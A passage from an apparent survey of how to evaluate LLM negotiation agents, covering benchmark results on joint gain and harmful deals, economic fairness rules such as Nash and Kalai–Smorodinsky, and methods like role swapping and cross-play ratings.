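*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) applied most of these measures to its own benchmark of shopping, food delivery, taxi and rental deals. The revised version has 160 tasks, five for each of the four kinds of deal in each of eight market layouts. The layouts range from one buyer and one seller to several of each with several products. Each model played both sides, with up to 20 rounds to agree on a price and other terms. Before every message, the agents wrote private notes estimating the other side's limit and tactics.

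The researchers plotted every agreed contract by each side's gain, measured as a share of the largest joint gain available. The frontier is the line where the two shares add up to 1, and a contract counted as reaching it if it fell within a margin of 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the frontier most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, while GPT-5.4 reached it in 14.5%.

They also counted the agreements that were both near the frontier and reasonably balanced. These made up 8.5% of Claude's agreements and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's, and none of the five models exceeded 8.9%. An agreement counted as balanced if the two sides' shares multiplied together came to at least 0.20, a generous threshold that on the frontier allows one side to take up to about 72% of the joint gain. Even so, well over half of Claude's agreements near the frontier were too lopsided to count, compared with a little under half of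 GPT-5.4's.

An agent can miss the frontier nearly every time and still realise most of the available joint gain. Agreed contracts reached 57% of the maximum joint gain on average for InternVL3-38B, the weakest of the five models on this measure, and 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest.

But these averages cover only agreed contracts. When Liu and colleagues counted failed negotiations and harmful deals as zero, Gemini's average fell to 54% and InternVL3's to 29%. Timeouts can't explain much of this. InternVL3 ran out of time in 8.2% of tasks, which alone would have lowered its average only from 57% to about 52%. Most of the rest of the drop presumably came from contracts that left one side worse off than no deal.

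In the revised version, the benchmark's main score gives any valid first-round deal 20 points out of 100 before considering its quality. The compromise between B and S would get about 22, nearly all of it for agreeing. A harmful deal gets the same small penalty as a failed negotiation, about 2.6 points. Because the score doesn't distinguish between these two outcomes, evaluators should also report how often deals harmed each side and by how much.

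The first version of *AgenticPay*, from February 2026, had 111 tasks in which buyers and sellers bargained over price. The three best models closed every deal and scored between 81.7 and 86.9, about twice the revised version's best score of 42.3. The researchers changed the tasks, the models and the scoring, so this is not a controlled comparison, but one would expect scores to fall when agents have more terms to negotiate. When price was the only term, agents got all of the joint gain by agreeing on any valid price. In the revised version, they also had to work out which side cared more about each of the other terms.

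Agents did far better in the simpler supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, with failures counted as zero. They had to settle only a quantity and a total payment. The payment cancels out, like the price between B and S, so the joint gain depends only on the quantity. Both agents also knew the production cost, the retail price and the profit formulas, and the seller lacked only one fact, whether demand was high or low. The agents in *AgenticPay* had to discover much more about each other, which probably explains much of the difference.

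The check for harm is necessary even with figures this high. The weakest tier of models reached 91.0% of the maximum, but about a fifth of their negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one party.

The supply-chain results also depend heavily on how the evaluator treats delay. Ideally rational agents would have taken 1.25 rounds on average, while the language models took 2.98. After a deduction for each extra round, the models' efficiency fell from 95.4% to 66.2%. The strongest models lost their advantage, finishing at 65.3% compared with 65.4% for the weakest, because they spent more rounds looking for a better contract. But the deduction was severe. In some conditions, one side lost 60% of the deal's value with every round, even though a round between two language models takes seconds. The researchers treat the discounted figure as a stress test. Unless the principals lose something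 by waiting, the undiscounted figure better measures how well the agents served them.

### Knowing what the other side wants

In experiments by Cosentino and colleagues, telling an agent the other side's preferences did not reliably help that agent, although it should if agents miss joint gain because they don't know each other's preferences. The agents negotiated a car sale covering ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and interior. The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition, with neither agent, one agent or both receiving a ranked list of what the other side cared about.

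The study scored each side's result from 0, for the worst contract that side could be asked to sign, to 1, for its ideal contract. Walking away also scored 0, so no permitted deal could leave a side worse off than no deal. We therefore can't use the study to tell whether information makes harmful deals less likely.

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result was 0.069 higher than when neither agent had it, and the seller's was 0.044 lower. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%.

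To find out how this happened, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They measured how far the agent had moved toward what it thought the other side wanted, and whether the new offer was also better for its own priorities. When agents made a concession, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost nothing in return on price. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from cases in which the buyer conceded.

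The same mistake is easy to reproduce with B and S. Suppose they are close to agreeing on the compromise of slow delivery, a short contract and a price of 20. S's agent then learns how much B wants fast delivery, and offers it without asking for anything in return. This raises the joint gain from 15 to 45 but leaves the agent's own principal worse off, because B's gain rises from 5 to 45 while S's falls from 10 to zero. If the agent had asked for a long contract in return, the joint gain would have been 85, and S would have had 50 of it.

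Information seemed to improve the deals themselves. In a second experiment, the average distance to the frontier was 0.084 when neither agent was informed and 0.053 when both were. But when both were informed, requiring them to plan a trade before each offer raised the failure rate from 13% to 20%.

These distances also leave out failed negotiations. Before the planning requirement, 5% of negotiations failed when neither agent was informed, compared with 13% when both were. The two sides' results added up to 1.10 in the average deal between uninformed agents and 1.17 between informed ones. Counting failures as zero lowers these totals to about 1.05 and 1.01, which puts the informed agents slightly behind. But this reversal depends on the uninformed agents' 5% failure rate. In the first experiment, 13% of negotiations failed under the same condition, and at that rate the informed agents would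 be ahead again. With 100 negotiations per condition, it isn't clear whether the information increased the total gain.

It's also unclear how far the finding extends to other models. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B and the replication used DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models. In *TERMS-Bench*, the effect of extra information depended on the model and on what it was told. *TERMS-Bench* gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and stance. This closed only about 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best strategy against that simulator. Giving it the actual values closed the whole gap and more. GPT-4o-mini barely improved even with the actual values.

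So a strong model can clearly benefit from knowing the other side's limit when haggling over price. It only has to hold out for a price near that limit. A list of priorities across ten terms is harder to use, because the agent has to find something to ask for with each concession and keep track of the whole package over several rounds. *AgenticPay* also offers some evidence on this, though only from one open model on 32 tasks. Removing the private notes about the other side lowered the model's score from 24.5 to 20.3, while a much more elaborate simulation of the opponent raised it only from 24.5 to 25.9.

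### The same joint gain from different conduct

Agents can also reach the same efficiency while behaving very differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. The players took turns proposing a total of nine swaps, and the researchers paid people according to how much the value of their chips increased.

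The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents, programs written for this game that infer the other players' likely values from the swaps those players accept and refuse. To find the maximum, the researchers calculated the allocation of chips with the highest total value that left no player worse off than at the start. This maximum is Jmax for three players instead of two.

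The results below are for the version with three colours. The last two columns describe only the proposals that another player accepted.

| Group | Share of the maximum joint gain | Proposer's average gain | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

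The difference in efficiency between 59% and 62% is well within chance, but people gained nearly three times as much as GPT-4o from the swaps they proposed. Efficiency alone is therefore not enough to judge whether GPT-4o is a fair substitute for a person. People tended to offer about one chip for one chip, which seems fair even though the chips had different values to different players. GPT-4o offered nearly two for one, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. It also tended to give away chips early that it needed for better swaps later.

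The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and other players often refused. They still created the most joint gain, because they lost only a turn when a swap was refused and learned something about the other players' values. Ranking the groups by how often players accepted each other's proposals would have given a badly wrong order for joint gain.

GPT-4o's generosity hurt its group little because whatever one copy gave away, another copy received. Against a Bayesian agent, the same generosity might have handed most of the gain to the other side without lowering the total. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so they could not measure this. The language models they used date from 2024, and newer ones may well bargain harder, but an evaluator who tests an agent only against copies of itself still could not measure how much of the gain it would give up to a different agent.

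## Judging whether the gains were divided fairly

Fast delivery with a long contract gives the buyer (B) and the supplier (S) a joint gain of 85 at any price. At a price of 0, B gains 55 and S gains 30. At a price of 40, B gains 15 and S gains 70. Both deals are on the Pareto frontier, harm neither side and have an efficiency of 100%, so an evaluator needs a rule for dividing gains to judge which is fairer.

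Economists have proposed several. The table shows the price each rule picks for B and S, leaving out deals that harm either side.

| Rule | The deal it picks | Price | B's gain | S's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | highest joint gain | any | 15 to 55 | 30 to 70 |
| Largest minimum | highest gain for the side that gains less | 12.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Nash | highest product of the two gains | 12.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
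| Equal points | same total points for each, ignoring outside options | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | each side gets the same share of the most it could have gained | 17.6 | 37.4 | 47.6 |

Apart from the largest sum, the other four rules give similar prices, between 12.5 and 17.6 on a possible range of 0 to 40. If S's agent regularly gets a price of 35, the evaluator can call the division lopsided without deciding which of the four is right. The choice of rule matters more when the parties can't pay each other, or when their points are in different units.

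### The sum, the minimum and the product

The largest-sum rule counts a point the same whoever gets it. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* lists several philosophical arguments for the rule, starting with Harsanyi's in the 1950s. It also cites Myerson (1981), who studied parties that don't yet know which bargaining problem they will face and showed that only this rule has "time independence", meaning roughly that it makes no difference whether they settle before or after they find out. The rule seems sensible for two firms that expect to make hundreds of deals, since a firm that does badly in one can hope to do well in another. But it doesn't specify how B and S should divide the gains from a single deal.

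The largest-minimum rule judges a deal by the smaller of the two sides' gains. The economist Ismail Saglam traces its equal-gains form to the philosopher John Rawls (1971), and its mathematical justification to Kalai (1977). As the price rises, B's gain falls and S's rises, so the smaller gain is largest when the two are equal. Solving 55 − p = 30 + p gives a price of 12.5.

Nash's (1950) rule in *The Bargaining Problem* is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. For B and S, that product is (55 − p)(30 + p). The two gains add up to 85, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the price is again 12.5. Nash noted that his rule gives both parties the same profit whenever they can pay each other in money and value each extra dollar equally. The evaluator has to exclude harmful deals before multiplying, because two losses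 also have a positive product.

The three rules give different answers in Nash's own example, in which two people barter without money. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigned a value to each item for each person. Under his rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and gets the pen, the toy and the knife. The table compares this trade with two small changes to it.

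| Deal | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's deal | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 |
| Bill keeps the ball | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Bill also gives Jack the box | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |

The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so the largest-sum rule leaves it with Bill. The box is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but the largest-minimum rule gives it to Jack because he is gaining less. The main objection to the largest-minimum rule is that it takes almost any amount from one side to give the other a little more, as long as the other still has less. Nash's rule falls between the two and gives Jack the ball but not the box.

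### Nash's conditions

Nash didn't start from the product. He set out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only the product meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states them as four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the rule picks a deal on the frontier.
- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain the same amount.
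- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's points by a constant doesn't change which deal the rule picks.
- Contraction independence: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen deal is still possible, the rule still picks it.

The proof is short for B and S. None of their deals has a joint gain above 85, so all of them fit in a larger, imaginary set containing every pair of gains that adds up to 85 or less. B and S are interchangeable in this set, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality they should gain 42.5 each. Their real deals include this one, at a price of 12.5. By contraction independence, removing the imaginary deals doesn't change the answer. Where this argument doesn't apply directly, Nash first rescaled the parties' points so that it would, which scale invariance allows.

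One objection to using Nash's rule to judge fairness is that it gives a party less for being more cautious about risk. This may be a good prediction of how people bargain, but it is hard to defend as fair. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the candidate may charge on imports from the Union. The Union wants a low tariff and the candidate wants a high one. If both sides' payoffs change at a constant rate with the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at 1/2. If the candidate is more cautious, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 1/3.

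B's and S's points come from trade-offs against price, so they don't measure either side's attitude to gambles. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the running example. But Nash's theory assumes points that reflect how people choose between gambles, so an evaluator who applies his rule to price-based points is in effect assuming that both principals are neutral about risk.

### What each side could have hoped for

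Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, gives an example that makes it look doubtful. Abe and Bea share a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe will be full after two-thirds. Nash's rule gives each of them half, just as it would if Abe wanted the whole serving. Abe therefore gets 75% of what he wants, while Bea gets only 50%.

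Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's axioms with a different set of four, which also leads to a single rule. The rule gives both sides the same fraction of their aspiration, the most each could gain without harming the other. Bea would get 60% of the broccoli and Abe 40%, so each would have 60% of what they want. The rule is based on the principle that a party whose possibilities improve shouldn't end up with less.

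B's aspiration is 55, reached at a price of 0, and S's is 70, reached at a price of 40. Setting (55 − p)/55 equal to (30 + p)/70 gives a price of 17.6, at which each side gets 68% of its aspiration. This assumes B and S have to choose one definite deal. If they could also agree to a random draw between two deals, both aspirations would rise slightly and the price would be about 16.5.

The weakness of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that deals nobody expects to sign affect the result. Suppose the highest permitted price were 20 instead of 40. The most S could then gain without harming B is 55, from slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 15. B's aspiration is also 55, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky price falls from 17.6 to 12.5, although 17.6 is still allowed. Nash's price stays at 12.5. In many benchmarks the evaluator chose the price range, perhaps without much thought, and it seems wrong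 for that choice to decide what counts as fair, so Nash's rule is safer there. One can still argue that S should get less because it has lost some good options.

Whichever rule the evaluator uses, turning it into a score can mislead. The Nash product changes slowly near its peak, so moderate unfairness barely lowers it. With fast delivery and a long contract, the largest possible product is about 1,806. A price of 0 still gives 91% of that, and a price of 40 gives 58%. *AgenticPay* also uses this product to test whether an agreement is balanced, and its test would accept any price up to about 31.5 here. A low product can also come from an inefficient deal that the two sides divided equally. Reporting the two gains alongside any such score avoids both problems.

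### Doubling one side's points

Suppose someone doubles all of B's points, including those for its outside option. B's preferences stay the same because only the unit of measurement has changed, but its gain from fast delivery and a long contract is now 110 − 2p instead of 55 − p.

| Rule | Price with the original points | Price with B's points doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | any | 0 |
| Largest minimum | 12.5 | 26.7 |
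| Equal points | 15 | 36.7 |
| Nash | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.6 | 17.6 |

The sum is now 140 − p. Each extra point of price takes two points from B and gives S only one, so the largest-sum rule picks a price of 0. The largest-minimum rule instead raises the price until S's gain matches B's, because B now appears to gain a great deal at any price. Nash's price doesn't change, because doubling one gain doubles every product, and neither does the Kalai–Smorodinsky price, because B's aspiration doubles along with its gain.

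Nalebuff faced this problem when his company negotiated with one 2,000 times its size, which could save $5 million by buying the ingredients more cheaply. The larger company said the money would be life-changing for Nalebuff's side and hardly noticeable for its own, so it asked for 80% of the savings to make both sides benefit about equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up 80%. Both arguments start from the fact that a dollar mattered less to the larger company, but the larger company compared gains, while Nalebuff's side compared sacrifices, meaning how far each side would fall short of its ideal.

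For B and S, equal sacrifices would mean a price of 20, with each side 20 points short of its aspiration. Nalebuff cites mixed evidence on which comparison people find fairer. In a 1974 experiment, participants dividing tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifices. In a game from a 1979 study, three of nine results were exactly equal gains and five more came close.

Benefits are hard to compare between people. By asking B how much it would pay for fast delivery, an evaluator can learn how B compares one outcome with another, but not whether 10 points matter as much to B as to S. The largest-sum and largest-minimum rules both require that second comparison. Stating everything in money provides it, but treats a dollar as equally important to a struggling tenant and a large landlord. Nash's rule doesn't require the comparison, so it can't give the tenant extra weight either.

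Evaluators often try to solve this problem by normalising each side's gains so that 0 is its outside option and 1 is its aspiration. B's gain becomes (55 − p)/55 and S's becomes (30 + p)/70. Doubling B's points then no longer changes the result of any rule. The largest-minimum rule now gives a price of 17.6 and is equivalent to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The largest-sum rule, which previously favoured no particular price, now gives a price of 0, because each one-point increase in price takes 1/55 from B's gain and adds only 1/70 to S's. At a price of 0, B would reach its full aspiration and S would get 43% of the gain it aspired to.

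So normalising replaces one comparison with another, because it assumes that getting the best possible deal matters equally to both sides, even though S's best deal is worth 15 points more than B's. When Cosentino and colleagues added a buyer's score to a seller's on a scale from 0 to 1, their total depended on much the same assumption. An evaluator can reasonably make this assumption, but she should check whether a different scale changes her ranking of agents.

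### Envy

Another test of fairness is whether a division is envy-free, meaning that neither party would rather have the other's share. This test doesn't require comparing one party's points with the other's. Suppose Ana and Ben have one book, two hats and three balls to divide, as in the *Deal or No Deal?* dialogues. Ana values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and each ball at 0. Ben values the book at 1, each hat at 0 and each ball at 3. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each.

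In one division, Ana gets a hat and two balls, while Ben gets the book, the other hat and one ball. Ana's share is worth 3 points to her and Ben's is worth 4 to him, so their scores are close. But Ben's share would be worth 7 to Ana, and Ana's would be worth 6 to Ben, so each envies the other and both would be better off if they swapped.

In another division, Ana gets the book and both hats, worth 10 points to her, and Ben gets all three balls, worth 9 to him. Ben's share is worth nothing to Ana, and hers is worth only 1 point to him, so neither envies the other. Their scores differ by one point in both divisions, so an evaluator who looked only at the difference would miss the problem with the first one. Doubling Ben's points wouldn't change whether either envies the other, because each person compares the two shares using only their own values.

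An envy-free division can be inefficient. If Ana gave one hat to Ben, who has no use for it, she would lose 3 points and he would gain none, but neither would envy the other. More than one division can also pass the test. Giving the book to Ben would leave him with 10 points and Ana with 6, also without envy. Assuming both get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule would leave the book with Ana, because 10 times 9 is more than 6 times 10.

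The test works best when people divide a common pool. It doesn't fit B and S, because a buyer can't take over a supplier's side of a contract and compare it with its own. It also doesn't account for outside options, so an envy-free division can still leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal.

### Should a weak outside option mean a smaller share?

Dividing the gains equally gives a price of 12.5, and dividing the points equally gives 15. The difference comes entirely from the outside options. If S's outside option fell from 20 to 0, the equal-gains price would fall to 2.5 and S would end up with 52.5 points instead of 62.5, losing half a point for each point its outside option fell. The equal-points price would stay at 15.

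One reason to consider outside options is that they show how much the deal added. B could have had 25 points without S, so S has no obvious claim to any of them. Ignoring outside options can also leave a party worse off than with no deal. If B's outside option were worth 70 points, splitting the points equally would still give a price of 15 and leave B with 65, so B should refuse.

Yet a party's outside option can be weak for reasons unrelated to what it deserves. S may have no other customer because its warehouse burned down, or because B warned other buyers away. Splitting the gains equally benefits B in either case and gives it an incentive to make S's alternatives worse before the talks begin. Someone who needs a job to pay next month's rent would also get a lower "fair" wage than an equally good candidate with savings.

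Part of this disagreement comes from using the same theory for two purposes. Kıbrıs explains that Nash meant his rule to describe what rational bargainers would agree to, while others use it to recommend an agreement, as an arbitrator would. People with poor alternatives tend to accept worse terms, so a rule that describes bargaining has to reflect this, but that doesn't mean an arbitrator should recommend those terms.

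Equal gains seem the better default for evaluating agents. The agents usually take their principals' outside options as given, and it would be odd to blame B's agent because S had nowhere else to sell. If one party has damaged the other's outside option, the evaluator should measure gains from that option as it was before the damage. If she is studying a market where many principals are desperate, she should also report total points, because equal gains could make very unequal outcomes look fair.

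With assigned preferences, she can also test which standard the agents follow. She could lower S's outside option from 20 to 0, rerun the negotiation many times and measure how far the average price moves. A fall of about 10 points would be consistent with equal gains, and no change would be consistent with equal points. A much larger fall would suggest that B's agent was exploiting S's weakness, or that S's agent was conceding more than it needed to.

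### Rescoring a benchmark for fairness

Researchers have tried several of these rules on an existing benchmark. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted a game used to teach negotiation. Six parties with different interests negotiate five issues in a construction project, such as a harbour sports complex. Each party has a private score for every deal and a threshold it needs to reach, which usually also serves as its outside option. The leading party proposes the final deal, which succeeds if at least five of the six parties reach their thresholds, including the leading party and one other party with a veto.

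A deal can therefore succeed while leaving one party worse off than no deal would. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with more models. The table shows how often three of these models succeeded in 20 runs of each game, then how often they satisfied all six parties.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
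|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 55% / 5% | 80% / 0% | 85% / 0% |
| Base game, reworded | 55% / 0% | 60% / 15% | 95% / 5% |
| Game 1 | 35% / 5% | 25% / 5% | 80% / 30% |
| Game 2 | 15% / 15% | 40% / 40% | 30% / 15% |
| Game 3 | 55% / 55% | 0% / 0% | 80% / 80% |

Qwen succeeded about equally often in the base game and Game 3, but every successful deal in the base game left one party below its threshold, while every successful deal in Game 3 satisfied all six parties. This is partly because of the games themselves. Each has 55 possible deals that count as successes, of which 12 satisfy all six parties in the base game and 35 do in Game 3. An evaluator who saw only the success rates would not know that the base-game deals harmed someone.

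To check whether the agents were teaming up against one party, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues rescored the deals by the sum, minimum and product of the six scores. The minimum and product mostly rose and fell with the sum during the negotiation, and the researchers concluded that nobody was dominating. They plotted two models, and the sum tended to fall over time for the weak one, Phi-3.5-mini, and rise for the strong one.

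This is only weak evidence that the deals were fair, because the researchers used total scores without subtracting the thresholds. The example of B and S shows how this can mislead. The compromise of slow delivery, a short contract and a price of 20 gives each side 30 points, for a product of 900. Changing to a long contract gives B 20 points and S 80, for a higher product of 1,600, but leaves B below its threshold. An evaluator that subtracts the thresholds first gets a product of 50 for the compromise and rejects the other deal before multiplying. Similarly, in the six-party game, the party with the lowest score could be well above its threshold while a party with a higher score was below its own.

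Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that the benchmark doesn't rank models consistently. Mistral-Small beat Qwen in Game 2 but failed every run of Game 3, where Qwen succeeded in 80%. Across 16 versions of the prompt, GPT-4o mini's success rate in the base game ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. With 20 runs per condition, small differences could easily be chance, but these differences are too large to dismiss. A claim that one model negotiates more fairly than another would need to hold across several games and prompts.

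Success rates can improve when one party is selfish. When the researchers told the agent for an environmental group to be greedy, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 55% to 80% and Qwen's from 85% to 95%. The greedy party finished about 13 points above the negotiating group's overall score with GPT-4o mini and about 25 points above it with Qwen. The increases in success may be due to chance, but the success rate, which is the usual measure, did not show that one party was taking more.

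García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had earlier measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. This is the average difference between the amounts two parties get, taken over all pairs and counting each party paired with itself as zero, divided by twice the average amount. It is 0 when everyone gets the same. Inequality was highest when agents were greedy. The coefficient does not depend on the total gain, so a deal in which B and S gain 5 points each scores the same as one in which they gain 42.5 each.

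García and colleagues also found that most acceptable deals were on the Pareto frontier, including 62 of the 77 they counted in the base game. (The later study counted 55 acceptable deals, and both teams reported faults in the original code.) Game 3 was an exception, with only 34 of 89 acceptable deals on the frontier. Once the parties have reached a deal on the frontier, the main thing left to judge is how they divided the gains.

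Their most damaging result is that one agent could reach such deals without negotiating. When six GPT-4o mini agents negotiated, they succeeded in 80% of ten runs. When the leading party's agent worked alone, using only the public description of the game and a single attempt at reasoning, it succeeded in 90%, and the deals were about as equal. The description already suggests what most parties want, and the other agents don't vote, because the software accepts any deal that meets their thresholds. A fair division in this game may therefore show only that the leading party's agent was good at guessing what the others would accept.

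## Telling an agent's skill from its counterpart's weakness

Suppose the two agents agree on fast delivery, a long contract and a price of 35, so the supplier (S) gains 65 of the 85 points and the buyer (B) gains 20. S's agent may have bargained very well, or B's agent may have given in to the first demand. A thousand more negotiations between the same agents in the same roles wouldn't show which, because either explanation would lead to the same prices. The evaluator has to replace one of the agents and see how the result changes.

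An evaluator can have a model negotiate with a copy of itself (mirror play), a different model (cross play), a program written to act as the counterpart, or recruited people. Her choice should depend on whether she wants to learn about the joint gain, how it was divided, or why an agent fell short.

### Swapping the roles

Suppose she tests two agents, X and Y, on the buyer and supplier case. The results below are invented. Every pair agrees on fast delivery and a long contract, so only the average price differs.

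| | X negotiates for S | Y negotiates for S |
|---|---|---|
| X negotiates for B | price 20: B gains 35, S gains 50 | price 12: B gains 43, S gains 42 |
| Y negotiates for B | price 28: B gains 27, S gains 58 | price 20: B gains 35, S gains 50 |

When X negotiates for S and Y for B, X gains 58 points and Y gains 27, a lead of 31. When they swap sides, X leads by only 1, 43 to 42. The lead shrinks because S's position is better than B's. When either agent negotiates against a copy of itself, S gains 15 points more than B. That advantage adds 15 to X's lead when X represents S and subtracts 15 when X represents B. Averaging the two leads cancels the advantage of S's position and leaves 16, which is X's real advantage over Y.

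The evaluator still can't tell whether X is strong or Y is weak. Every price in the table equals 20 plus the skill of S's agent minus the skill of B's agent, as long as X's skill is 8 points higher than Y's. A skill of 8 for X and 0 for Y fits the table as well as 0 for X and −8 for Y. To find out, she needs to compare them with other agents or with an independent standard of good bargaining.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* shows how large the role effect can be. Its researchers had five models haggle over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and all 25 pairings used the same 600 listings, making 15,000 negotiations. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), which relays a Yale announcement, is almost certainly about the same study. It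 names neither the paper nor the models, but the numbers match and four of the five researchers are at Yale.

The table shows each model's average share of the surplus in the deals it made.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Sellers took about 63% on average. An evaluator who tested o3 only as a buyer and DeepSeek only as a seller would have ranked DeepSeek higher, although o3 did better than DeepSeek in both roles, by 12 points as a buyer and 27 as a seller. Part of the sellers' advantage probably comes from the rule that the seller always posts the first price. Swapping roles removes the sellers' advantage from the comparison between models, but the evaluator would also need to vary who opens to separate the effect of selling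 from the effect of going first.

An average over both roles can also hide useful information. DeepSeek's share was 11 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's when buying and 8 points lower when selling. Their averages are almost level, at about 42% and 41%, but a company that only buys should prefer DeepSeek.

### What two copies of a model can show

Mirror play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself, can measure how much joint gain the two copies find, but not how good the model is at getting a larger share. Any extra share one copy gets comes from the other, so the model's average over both roles is always half the surplus.

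Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used mirror play for this purpose on their business-school cases. They screened 326 models and kept 13. In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of MBA students averaged 0.874 on a scale of joint gain. Pairs of GPT-5 agents scored 0.960, significantly more than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.754, both significantly less. The researchers then added prompts that had each agent track the other side's likely preferences and plan its next move. Claude's score rose to 0.903 and Gemini's to 0.860, and no model remained significantly worse than the students.

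These results are encouraging about what models can do for two principals at once. But the researchers had screened the models on the same job case and dropped any that failed to complete it with a valid agreement, so they compared students only with models that had already completed the case.

Two copies of a model also share its habits, which may make cooperation unusually easy. If both copies of X state their priorities openly, they will quickly settle on fast delivery and a long contract. If X meets an agent that conceals its priorities or lies about them, X's openness may leave its principal with a much worse deal. Pairing a model with itself can also hide excessive generosity, as in the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues, where one copy of GPT-4o received what another gave away.

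Mirror play does show how much a model's behaviour favours one role. In the 15,000-negotiation tournament, two copies of DeepSeek divided the surplus almost evenly, while an o3 seller took 67.7% from an o3 buyer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found even larger differences between providers in its supply-chain experiments. Buyers took on average 40% of the surplus when both agents were OpenAI models, 50% when both were Google's Gemini models and 70% when both were Alibaba's Qwen models.

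That 70% could mean that Qwen models buy well or that they sell badly, and we can't tell which from mirror play alone. So the researchers also paired the most capable model from each provider with the others. Qwen kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller in these pairings, close to the 30% that Qwen sellers averaged against Qwen buyers. Selling badly therefore seems to explain at least part of the 70%. The comparison is rough, because the 30% is an average over Qwen models of different sizes, and the buyer's share in their mirror play ranged from 53% to 91%.

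### Turning cross play into a rating

Cross play produces a table of results for every pair, and evaluators usually want one number for each model. PieArena's researchers ran each pairing six times in each role, balanced who spoke first, and estimated the ratings with a statistical model. For models i and j, let d be i's share of the joint gain minus j's. The statistical model predicts

expected d = g(θi − θj + γx + φs)

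Here θ is a model's skill, x indicates which side spoke first, γ is the advantage of speaking first, and φs is the advantage of one role over the other in scenario s. The function g is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction within the possible range, and actual results scatter around that prediction. In the invented results for X and Y, φ would account for S's 15-point advantage, and the difference in θ would account for X's 16-point advantage.

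Older rating systems, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, often record only who won and update after every match, so the order of matches can affect the rating. Zhu and colleagues instead fit all the results at once, so order doesn't matter, and use the size of each lead. Because only differences in skill affect the prediction, they set Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero and rate the other models relative to it. GPT-5 was the clear leader at haggling over price, but in cases with more issues, several leading models were too close to separate unless the agents had the extra planning prompts.

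A single skill rating can't show that a model buys well but sells badly. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash would get similar ratings, so the formula would predict similar results for them against the same opponent, whether they were buying or selling. An evaluator can give each model separate buyer and seller ratings, but would need more negotiations to estimate them.

A more serious problem for two-sided scoring is that the rating measures each side's share of the joint gain but ignores the size of that gain. In the compromise of slow delivery, a short contract and a price of 20, S gains 10 of the 15 points, or 67%. With fast delivery, a long contract and the same price, S gains 50 of 85, or 59%. S's agent would therefore earn a higher rating for the compromise, even though the other deal gives S five times as much. PieArena also records the total gain, which an evaluator should read alongside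 the rating.

### What a stronger agent does to the weaker side

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens as agents improve, using more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. The agents divided items, bargained over a treaty or decided together how to spend a budget. One measure of capability was a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The study also varied how much reasoning text a model could generate before acting.

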